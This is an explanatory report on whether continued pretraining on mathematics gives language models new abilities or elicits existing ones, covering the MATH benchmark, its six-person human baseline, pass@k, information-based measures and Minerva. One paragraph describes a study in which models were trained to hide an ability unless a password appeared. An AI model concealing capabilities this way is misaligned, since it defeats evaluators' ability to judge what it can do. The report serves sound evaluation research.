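# Continued pretraining on mathematics and the human scores on the MATH benchmark: elicitation or new capability?

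## The MATH benchmark, its six human test-takers and continued pretraining

Researchers test language models on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions. Continued pretraining means training an existing language model further on new text, by the same method that first produced it. Between 2022 and 2024, Google, a group of university and open-source researchers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek each trained a model further on tens of billions of tokens or more of mathematical text. The models, Minerva, Llemma and DeepSeekMath, each solved more than 40% of the MATH test problems in at least one setting. The lowest human score reported in the paper that introduced MATH was 40%.

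The training may have produced gains like these by giving the models a new ability, or by elicitation, which means getting them to reliably show an ability they already had. Under either explanation, the comparison with people rests on a small test, in which six students each had an hour for 20 problems.

### How the training works

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates text by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to each token that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log P(token | all earlier tokens) over all tokens. A model with only this training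 is called a base model. It only continues text, so after a mathematics problem it may produce a solution or, as on a worksheet, a second problem.

Continued pretraining uses the same formula on different text. It starts with the weights from earlier training, and most of the new text is of one kind, here web pages, papers and exercises containing mathematics. Every token counts towards the sum, including those in the problem statements and the incidental text around them.

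Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to predict tokens, but on problems paired with worked answers. Developers usually compute the loss only on the answer tokens, as the sum of −log P(answer token | problem, earlier answer tokens). The larger difference is in the amount of data. At around 300 tokens for a problem and its solution, the 7,500 training problems in MATH make a little over two million tokens. Minerva's mathematical text had 38.5 billion, more than ten thousand times as many.

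Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They used both kinds of training on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had learned from ordinary text. They first trained it further on AMPS, 23 gigabytes of exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and from scripts that generate problems automatically. Then they fine-tuned it on the 7,500 MATH problems, half the time with the full solution as the target and half the time with the final answer alone. The two stages overlap because much of AMPS consists of problems with worked solutions, so a model can learn the layout of a good answer before fine-tuning starts. This makes it hard to say what continued pretraining has taught the model.

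In few-shot prompting, the experimenter puts a few solved examples into the model's input before the new problem, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. This is the usual way to get usable answers from a base model. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3, OpenAI's larger successor to GPT-2, eight examples. These contained only problems and final answers because there wasn't room for the worked solutions.

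### What MATH contains and how programs mark it

The problems come from contests such as the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which are for American high-school students, and the AIME, an invitational exam for those who do well on them. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 7,500 of the 12,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. They sorted them into seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, relative to its subject, so a level 5 prealgebra problem can be easier than a level 3 precalculus problem. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME questions are level 5. The test set leans towards harder problems, with 1,324 of the 5,000 at level 5, according to *MATH Level 5*, a page by the research group Epoch AI on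 its own runs of those problems. Problems that need a diagram include drawing code that a language model can read.

One of the 20 problems in the human test is to find the remainder when 1 + 2 + 2² + … + 2^100 is divided by 7. Adding the 101 terms by hand would take most of the hour, but they can be grouped in threes. The first three terms, 1 + 2 + 4, add up to 7, and each later group is that sum multiplied by a power of 2, so every group is a multiple of 7. The 101 terms make 33 such groups, with 2^99 and 2^100 left over. Since 2³ = 8 leaves a remainder of 1, so does 2^99 = (2³)^33, and 2^100 leaves 2. The answer is therefore 1 + 2 = 3. Every step is school arithmetic, and the difficulty is in noticing the grouping.

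Only the final answer, 3, counts towards the score. The model writes its answer inside a LaTeX box command, and a program extracts it and compares it with the answer key. Hendrycks and colleagues call this exact match, though the program ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. It gives no partial credit and no penalty for bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. The paper gives an example where GPT-2 finds the correct minimum of an algebraic expression, 8, through steps that do not follow from one another.

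Later testers found the original answer-checking program too strict or too brittle. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, uses a different checker for *MATH 500*, its test on 500 of the problems, because it found that checker much more reliable than the 2021 one at recognising correct answers in unexpected formats. Epoch AI runs three checkers side by side, one that compares strings, one that tests algebraic equivalence and one that uses a second language model to judge the match. A model can therefore gain points on MATH by learning to write answers in the expected format, which has little to do with mathematics. A model trained on a lot of neatly typeset mathematics has a good chance of gaining points this way.

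### One answer or many

A language model usually picks its next token partly at random, so it can produce two different solutions to the same problem. At a sampling temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token. Papers can therefore score a model's output in several ways, and whether a model appears to pass the human scores depends largely on which score a paper reports.

The single-answer score is the share of problems solved when the model gives one answer to each. It is the closest match to a student's exam score, although a student can go back and check their answers.

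With majority voting, the experimenter samples many solutions to a problem and submits the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. Suppose 30% of samples reach the right answer and the other 70% are spread over dozens of different mistakes, none of them common. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over a few hundred samples is almost always right. If instead 45% of samples give the same wrong answer, the vote is almost always wrong, which is worse than submitting a single sample. So voting helps when a model's errors are spread over many different answers. Nobody needs to know the right answer to hold the vote, so it is a legitimate way to take a test, though it takes much more compute than answering once.

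Pass@k is more generous: it counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled solutions has the right final answer. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model gets right once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@256 of 92%. Picking out the correct sample requires the answer key, so pass@k measures what a model can produce but is a poor guide to what a user would receive. It also counts lucky guesses. The remainder problem above has only seven possible answers, so a program guessing at random would reach a pass@20 of about 95%.

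The formula applies to a single problem, so using a whole benchmark's score as p gives the wrong result. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard research-level problems, or about 13%, in each of two runs. With p = 0.125, the formula would predict a pass@2 of 23%, or about eleven problems. The two runs together solved only eight, or 17%, because GPT-5 Pro mostly solved and missed the same problems both times. To get a benchmark's pass@k, one has to calculate it for each problem and then average the results.

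### Six students and twenty problems

Hendrycks and colleagues drew 20 problems at random from the test set and gave them to six university students. Each student had one hour, an average of three minutes per problem, and had to calculate by hand. The paper describes the students by their relation to mathematics. The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report from the scores, using the method explained below.

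| Participant | Score | Percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8/20 | 40% | 22–61% |
| Ambivalent towards mathematics | 13/20 | 65% | 43–82% |
| Likes mathematics | 14/20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| Likes mathematics | 15/20 | 75% | 53–89% |
| Perfect score on the AMC 10, several times at the US national olympiad | 18/20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| Three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18/20 | 90% | 70–97% |

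All six studied computer science, and the lowest scorer was a doctoral student in the field. Four were co-authors of the paper, and the other two were their friends or acquaintances. The paper does not name the six, so readers cannot tell which scores belong to people who helped build the test. The olympiad medallist lost only two marks, both to arithmetic errors that a calculator might have prevented. Hendrycks and colleagues call the exercise "a rough but informative comparison" and add that an expert with enough time should in theory score 100%.

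Twenty problems are few. A student who would solve half of the whole test set could easily draw a bad twenty and get eight. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For a proportion p out of n trials its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 out of 20 the centre comes to 0.416 and the half-width to 0.197, so the range runs from about 22% to 61%. For 18 out of 20 it runs from about 70% to 97%.

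A model is tested on all 5,000 problems, so at a score near 50% its interval is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. Nearly all the uncertainty in a claim that a model has outscored a person therefore comes from the person's score. A model that scores 50% has not clearly beaten the student who scored 40%, because that student might have scored 55% on the full test set. The gap between the lowest human score and the next one is also uncertain. All six people answered the same problems, which makes comparisons between them a little firmer than the overlapping intervals suggest. Still, even if the student with 13 correct answers solved everything the student with 8 did and five more, a gap at least that lopsided would arise by chance one time in 16 between two people of equal ability.

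The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from the random selection of problems. They leave out the choice of people, and no calculation can correct for that, because six computer science students from the authors' circle are not a sample of any wider population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that the human baseline come from a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the machine. Such a group would very probably score far below these six on MATH.

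Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, nevertheless plots the best MATH score of each year as a percentage of a single human baseline. That percentage depends on whose score is the baseline. If a model solves half the problems, its score is 125% of the lowest student's, 70% of the average of the six, and 56% of that of either of the two best. Below, "human level" on MATH means one of these people's scores, and the text gives the number.

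Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) put far more effort into the human comparison for *SOOHAK*, a new benchmark that reaches up to research mathematics, but still did not arrive at a single human score. They recruited 25 people in five teams, from olympiad medallists to researchers with doctorates. The teams had a nominal four and a half hours for 79 problems and could use any tool except AI, including computer algebra and web search. The best team, mathematics undergraduates with contest experience, solved 30 problems, or 38%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved raises the score to 50.6%, which is pass@k with teams in place of samples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat both figures, solving 60.8% with one answer per problem, while several weaker models scored between the two. The researchers with doctorates did worse than the top undergraduates. Son and colleagues attribute this to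 the format, since a broad timed test suits people trained for contests. The same surely holds for MATH, where three minutes a problem favours anyone who has seen the tricks before.

### From 6.9% in 2021

In 2021, models scored far below the human test-takers. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested was a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), trained on AMPS and fine-tuned. It solved 6.9% of the test problems, including about 15% of those at level 1 and about 4% of those at level 5. With few-shot prompting, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved 5.2% and a 13-billion-parameter version solved 3.0%.

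Some of that weakness came from how the models were tested. GPT-3 had to give its final answer within 20 tokens, without showing any working, so its 5.2% is closer to a lower bound on its ability than a measurement of it. But when the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 wrote out a solution before answering, its score fell to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that early mistakes threw off the later steps. When they gave a mid-sized GPT-2 the official solution without the final answer, it answered correctly only about 40% of the time, so poor prompting cannot fully explain its weakness.

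The same paper reports an early, small-scale result on mathematical pretraining. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on AMPS scored 5.4% after fine-tuning, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not seen AMPS. The paper gives the GPT-3 score as 5.2% in one place and 5.6% in another. Adding three gigabytes of questions and answers from the website Math StackExchange did not help. A slightly larger GPT-2 scored 6.0% with them and 6.2% without, a difference too small to mean much on 5,000 problems. Because all these scores are so close to zero, the experiment could show that mathematical text helps, but hardly how much.

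Extending the trend in their results, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that strong performance would take new algorithms, not larger models alone. Minerva passed 40% the following year with 540 billion parameters, though only by majority voting. By 2026 the benchmark no longer separated the best models. Vals AI retired its 500-problem version with Gemini 3 Pro in the lead at 96.4%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found that the leading developers it surveyed had stopped reporting MATH scores.

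## How to tell elicitation from new capability

Scores from before and after training cannot show whether the training added an ability or elicited one the model already had. A base model that answers every problem with another problem scores zero, and so does one that cannot multiply. Further training might raise both to 50%. To tell such cases apart, researchers can check whether the model could already find correct answers given enough attempts, measure how much information the training put into its weights, or look for a method that needs fewer resources and gives the same gain. Regulators have also used a cruder measure, the share of computing power that went into the further training.

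### What the model could already reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget of sampling and search. Training is elicitation if it only makes some of these behaviours more likely, and it creates a new capability if it changes the set itself. On this view, the training method alone does not determine which of the two has occurred. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model solutions it would never have found, if they come from a search program or a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model was already doing.

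Li and Liu support this with a formula from physics. Let p0(y|x) be the probability that the base model answers prompt x with y, and q(y|x) the same probability after training. Each answer has an energy E(x,y), which is low for the answers that the training favours. The training then looks for the q that minimises

(average of E under q) + β · KL(q ‖ p0).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q has moved from p0, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is

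q(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp(−E(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In reinforcement learning, E is minus the reward.

Suppose the base model solves a problem in 1% of samples, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer, which start at 1 to 99, by exp(1/β). The success rate rises to only 2.7% at β = 1, but it reaches 60% at β = 0.2 and passes 99% at β = 0.1. On a benchmark this looks like a new skill, although training has only raised the odds of answers the model could already produce. If a solution starts with a probability of one in a trillion, the same multiplier at β = 0.1 makes it appear only about twice in a hundred million samples.

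The formula alone cannot distinguish elicitation from new capability. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so almost any change in behaviour fits the formula with a suitable choice of E. For supervised fine-tuning, Li and Liu define E from the ratio between an answer's probability in the training examples and its probability under the base model. With that choice, q equals the distribution of the training examples, whatever they contain, so even teaching a model a language it has barely seen would count as reweighting. Their definition therefore relies on the budget to separate elicitation from new capability. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept that has no unique estimator and depends on the model, the sampling method, the way of marking answers and the compute available.

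They distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Base model before training | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling | Examples or rewards that make it steady, as with an answer format |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but often enough to appear in many samples | A reward or checker that picks out the rare successes |
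| Barrier-crossing discovery | Can reach it only through a run of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, tools, or rewards for partial progress |
| Unsupported | Gives it no probability | New information, such as more data or stronger pretraining |

The middle two regimes have no fixed boundary. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A complete solution appears about once in 1,250 samples. With a budget of 10,000 samples, the model almost certainly finds one, and the problem belongs to the tail. With 100 samples, its chance is 8%, and the problem looks like a barrier. If training raises the accuracy of each step from 70% to 90%, the success rate for the whole solution rises from 0.08% to 12%. Whether that is a new capability depends on the sampling budget, so a claim about capability needs to specify one.

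Li and Liu wrote about training that follows pretraining, and their formula assumes that the model stays close to its starting point. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens usually has no penalty for moving away from that point. It also adds a lot of new text, and Li and Liu count additional data and stronger pretraining among the ways to reach behaviours that were out of range. Their framework therefore allows continued pretraining to produce new capability, but whether a particular run did so has to be measured.

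### Pass@k and guessing

Li and Liu treat the base model's ability to succeed when allowed more samples as the key evidence of tail reweighting. Pass@k measures this ability, so it is the usual proxy for accessible support. The typical comparison is between the base model's pass@k and the trained model's single-answer score. If the base model solves 70% of problems at least once in 256 tries and the trained model solves 50% on the first try, the training may only have made the base model's successes more reliable.

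But pass@k also counts lucky guesses, and many answers on MATH are small whole numbers. A model that picks a number between 1 and 100 at random is right 1% of the time, which is enough for a pass@256 of 92%. A model that can solve 20% of the problems and guesses at this rate on the rest would have a pass@256 of about 94%. Any later gain from training, up to a score of 94%, would look like elicitation. If the guesses were right only once in a thousand tries, as they would be for AIME answers, which run from 0 to 999, the same model's pass@256 would be about 38%. Whether a gain looks like elicitation can therefore depend on how often the model guesses correctly, which pass@k alone does not measure. The case for elicitation from Llama 2, a model without mathematical pretraining, relies on a pass@256 score, so it has to account for lucky guesses.

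Experimenters can partly correct for guessing by reading the reasoning in the successful samples for at least some of the problems. They can also count how many different answers the 256 samples contain, because one correct answer among 150 different ones is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. A third control is to change the numbers in a problem and see whether the model still finds the answer about as often.

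Pass@k can also understate what a model can do. If none of 256 samples is correct, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, and by the formula above, reinforcement learning can turn 1.2% into a near certainty. A base model may also fail in every sample for the same reason, such as never putting its answer in the box that the marking program looks for. A better prompt would help with that, but more samples would not.

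### Information absorbed during training

A model that already has an ability should need only a hint about when to use it, while a model without the ability has to take it in from the data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a quantity in bits. The experimenter trains a model on n examples in sequence, each with a question and an answer. Just before the model trains on an example, the experimenter records its loss, −log₂ p(answer | question). A loss of 4 bits means that the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1 in 16, and a loss of 0.5 bits means a probability of about 71%. At the end, the experimenter measures the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source. Then

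excess description length = (sum of the n recorded losses) − n × (final test loss).

The name comes from data compression. Suppose Alice has the questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have identical copies of the model. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that answer. Both then train their copies on the answer and move on to the next one. When they finish, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights. Part of her message was information that even the trained model cannot predict, and the subtraction removes that part. The rest is information that went into the model and helps it with new examples.

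Here are two runs of eight examples, each with a final test loss of 0.5 bits:

| | Losses on examples 1 to 8, in bits | Sum | Minus 8 × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick run | 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Slow run | 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 18 | 14 |

Both models start at 4 bits and end at 0.5, so testing them before and after training would not distinguish them. The first model needed only 4 bits of information to reach 0.5, while the second needed 14, so the first model's training looks more like elicitation.

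When a model only lacks an instruction, one example can remove much of its uncertainty about the task. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a pretrained model might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single worked example shows which kind of reply the experimenter wants. If eight readings of a task seem equally likely, ruling out seven of them removes 3 bits of uncertainty. By contrast, the measure is about zero for the random answers that Donoway and colleagues consider, because memorising them does not help a model predict new ones.

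Repeating the run with larger and larger training sets also helps distinguish elicitation from new capability. The experimenter divides each result by the number of examples. With elicitation, the result per example falls from the start, because the first few examples account for most of the result. When a model has to learn something with many parts, the result per example can rise first. Donoway and colleagues explain this with the coupon-collector problem, a classic puzzle about how many random cards one must buy to complete a set.

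In their version, a task has K separate parts, such as K theorems. Each example uses one part, chosen at random, and the model learns a part by seeing it once. A part it has not yet seen costs Δ extra bits of loss. After n examples, the expected excess description length is approximately

KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 theorems and Δ = 2 bits, this comes to about 0.09 bits per example after 10 examples. It peaks at 0.60 after 179 examples and falls to 0.20 after 1,000, when the model has absorbed nearly all of the 200 bits. The figure after 10 examples is low because a model that has seen ten of the theorems still fails on about nine in ten new problems.

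Answer formats complicate this. Suppose an unfamiliar format initially adds 2 bits per example to a model's loss, and unfamiliar mathematics adds 3. The model learns the format over 10 examples and the mathematics over 1,000, and both losses fall linearly. The excess description length is then about 1 bit per example after 10 examples, nearly all of it from the format. It falls to about 0.25 after 100 examples, then rises to about 1.5 after 1,000 as the model learns the mathematics. An experimenter who stopped at 100 examples would see a falling curve and wrongly conclude that the model already knew the mathematics.

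Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format beforehand, for example with a few-shot prompt. Neither remedy works cleanly for MATH solutions, because the written steps contain both the mathematics and the dataset's writing style, and no simple rule separates the two.

### Small updates with large effects

Donoway and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model called TinyStories. Their companion paper, *Bits That Count*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, covers tasks from arithmetic and reading comprehension to science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example produced a large part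 of a model's maximum score.

In the most convincing of these experiments, researchers first taught a model a skill that the target task needed, such as multiplication written with the usual operator sign. The target task then behaved like elicitation, whereas before it had behaved like teaching, and the amount of information at which small updates began to fall short dropped by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The researchers knew whether the model had the skill because they had taught it, and the measure was correct. Randomly shuffling the answers brought the measure down to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

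Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. Donoway and colleagues found that adapters do clearly worse than full fine-tuning once the excess description length per trained parameter passes a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. Limited storage can hardly explain the elicitation threshold, because *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that a model can store 3.95 bits per parameter when all its weights are trainable, dozens of times more. Donoway and colleagues leave open why the thresholds occur, so it is risky to apply them outside the settings where they measured them.

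An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway and others, NeurIPS 2025), counted parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the recovered share followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, which is too few to store much more than how to access knowledge the model already had.

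In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 numbers that modify Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each weight matrix could change only along fixed random combinations of its own strongest directions. The model's score on a 500-problem subset of MATH rose from 64.6% to 74.6%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 78.2%. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, less than the text of a typical MATH problem. They cannot contain the mathematics behind a ten-point gain, so almost all of it must have been in the model or in the fixed random directions before training began.

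That bound is very strict, but some of the gain may not be mathematical. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 76% before training in one experiment and 88.2% in another, where the baseline comes from a different research group. After training with 13 parameters, it scored about 91% in both, a gain of about 15 points over the first baseline but less than 4 over the second. The difference between the baselines probably comes from the prompt or the marking. The baseline for the MATH subset came from the same outside group. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the small update may have elicited memorized answers as well as skill.

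Morris and colleagues' comparison of training methods raises a problem for the information test. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K and supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. Both methods trained the same model on the same task, so the model's hidden ability was the same, yet supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from worked answers has to learn the wording along with the method, since nothing marks which tokens matter. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit per attempt, but all of that information is about success. Needing many bits under supervised training is therefore weak evidence of a new capability.

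A model with more mathematical training doesn't always need fewer bits, either. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters and then compressed them as far as they could while keeping 90% of the improvement. An adapter trained on mathematics needed 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B, but 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version with extra mathematical pretraining. If few bits meant that the ability was already there, the Math version should have needed fewer. These results do not refute Donoway and colleagues, who measure something else, because the two improvements were not equal and the numbers depend on the compression method. But they show that the number of bits an update needs depends on the model and the data together, so it is unsafe to use bits to compare how much different models already knew.

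### Measuring a whole pretraining run

Donoway and colleagues restrict their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, but in one respect their method fits pretraining even better. When a run passes over its text only once, the training software logs the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it. Adding up those losses gives the first term of the formula with no further computation.

Researchers have done something close to this for other kinds of training data. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. Their quick estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, which is nearly the same as excess description length. They call it a heuristic and prefer a slower method that compares a teacher model with a student. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) applied the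 quick estimate to 26 programs that generate synthetic training data, using a network about ten thousand times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model. Data with a larger area generally led to better predictions of ordinary text after further training, with a rank correlation of 0.64. However, the estimate often misranked programs that came from the same search.

Continued pretraining on mathematics would be harder to interpret than fine-tuning on MATH. In fine-tuning, the experimenter can score answers to MATH problems. In pretraining, the measurement includes every token, and the text contains theorems, notation, authors' names and the layout of web forums. A model could absorb a billion bits, and we could not tell from the total how many of them help with competition problems. Finzi and colleagues warn that their measure covers all the structure a model extracts, whether or not a particular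 task needs it.

The thresholds per parameter do not apply here either. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss during a run averages 0.05 bits per token above its final level. Over 38.5 billion tokens, a 540-billion-parameter model would absorb 1.9 billion bits, or 0.004 per parameter, which is below even the range for elicitation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens would absorb 0.86 bits per parameter, close to the threshold for teaching. The text could be equally new to both models, because the difference would come only from model size and run length.

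The training schedule also affects the result. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of a run, which tends to reduce the loss. Because the formula subtracts the final loss from every earlier one, this late drop increases the total for the whole run. Donoway and colleagues say that anyone comparing runs should keep the training method fixed. Minerva, Llemma and DeepSeekMath don't meet this condition, because they came from different organisations and used different starting models and recipes.

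A more practical approach would treat continued pretraining as the preparation, like the multiplication lessons in Donoway and colleagues' experiment. An experimenter would fine-tune the original model and the further-trained one on the same small but increasingly large sets of MATH problems, in the same format. If the information per example fell from the start in both models, the original probably had most of the ability already. If it rose at first in the original model but fell in the further-trained one, the mathematical text had probably supplied something the original lacked. This would require only the two sets of weights and a modest amount of computing.

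### Getting the same gain another way

The simplest test is whether a better prompt, a tool or a little fine-tuning improves the original model as much as continued pretraining did. If it does, the continued pretraining may not have added much capability. A prompt gives the clearest evidence of the three because it doesn't change the weights. A model that solves problems after seeing four worked examples on other topics must have had most of the ability already.

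The LessWrong post *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes ways to get labels from Llama 3.1 models without giving them any correct labels. One method uses a model's own predictions as the examples in its next prompt, and favours sets of predictions that are logically consistent. On GSM8K and three other datasets, this method recovered 83 to 100% of the gain from prompts with many correctly labelled examples. Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own predictions recovered 91 to 99% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct labels.

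Those results held for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels outperformed the substitute, and the post concludes that larger runs probably teach the model something new. That is plausible, but a model trained on its own labels also learns the errors in them, and more such data does not remove those errors. They could therefore account for part of the gap at 30,000 examples. Either way, a substitute that matches a small amount of training does not show what a large amount does, and a continued pretraining run uses billions of tokens, far more than 30,000 examples contain.

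A failed prompt is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a successful one. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a coding task. An experimenter who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models could not write the code. Ordinary base models are not trained to hide abilities, but they may still have some that no one has found the right prompt for.

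If a calculator gives a model the same gain as training did, the model's weakness was calculation, and the training may well have taught it to calculate. Li and Liu count tools among the things that extend what a model can reach. Getting the same gain with a tool therefore helps identify the missing skill, but it isn't evidence that the model had that skill before training.

Fine-tuning used as a substitute for continued pretraining has to be too small to have taught the ability itself. The 26 bytes used by Morris and colleagues easily meet that condition. The 7,500 training problems in MATH meet it less clearly, because a model could learn some standard tricks from their worked solutions. But they are a tiny fraction of the text in continued pretraining, so if fine-tuning on them alone brought the original model level with its further-trained version, the billions of extra tokens could hardly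 have been essential. The comparison is fair only if the further-trained version gets the same fine-tuning, since otherwise only the original model has practised the test format. Google ran a fine-tuning comparison of roughly this kind for Minerva.

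## Minerva: PaLM trained further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematics

Minerva started as PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had trained at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained each size further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The largest model, Minerva 540B, solved 50.3% of the MATH test problems by majority voting, compared with a previous best published score of 6.9%.

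### Keeping the formulas

The mathematical text contains 38.5 billion tokens, 17.5 billion from web pages and 21 billion from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. PaLM's original training text included neither collection. In the further training, web pages and arXiv papers each supplied 47.5% of the tokens, and general text from PaLM's original training supplied the other 5%.

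Ordinary web text is a poor source of mathematics because web pages usually store formulas in code that tells the browser how to draw them, and the programs that prepare the text for language models often delete that code along with menus and scripts. For example, "The roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 are 2 and 3" may become "The roots of are 2 and 3". Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), in *Minerva*, Google's blog post about the model, attribute its command of standard notation to training data that preserved the symbols.

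Google's pipeline first selected web pages whose source code contained a marker of MathML or MathJax, two common systems for displaying mathematics. About 80% of these pages also held their formulas as LaTeX or AsciiMath, a simpler notation, inside recognisable tags. The pipeline copied that version and deleted the surrounding display code, which often repeats the formula in another encoding. The other 20% generally had only MathML, which Google discarded. For the papers, Google started with the LaTeX source of 2 million, removed comments, bibliographies and appendices, filtered out files that were too long or had no section headings, and kept 1.2 million.

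MATH uses LaTeX for its problems and solutions, so PaLM may have done badly partly because it handled the notation poorly. Training on text full of LaTeX could fix that even if it taught the model no mathematics, and that part of the improvement would be elicitation. The arXiv papers in Minerva's training data may have contributed little beyond notation, since DeepSeek later found that such papers hardly helped with problems of this kind.

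### Up to four passes over the text

The three models trained for very different lengths of time. Since 95% of the tokens came from the mathematical text, each model made 0.95 × its training tokens ÷ 38.5 billion passes over that text.

| Model | Further training, in tokens | Passes over the mathematical text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 164 billion | 4.0 | 19 |
| Minerva 62B | 109 billion | 2.7 | 1.7 |
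| Minerva 540B | 26 billion | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The web collection was smaller than the collection of papers but had an equal share of the mix, so Minerva 8B made about 4.5 passes through the web pages and 3.7 through the papers. Minerva 540B did not complete one pass through either collection. Lewkowycz and colleagues call it "highly undertrained" compared with the other two Minerva models, and its 26 billion tokens of further training were a small fraction of PaLM's original training.

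### Scores before and after

For MATH, the prompt contained four worked examples from the training problems. The marking program used SymPy, a computer algebra library, to recognise equivalent answers such as 1/√3 and √3/3, which raised Minerva's scores by about one point. The majority votes used 256 samples per problem for the two smaller models and 64 for the largest.

| Size | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority voting |
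|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62B | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540B | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

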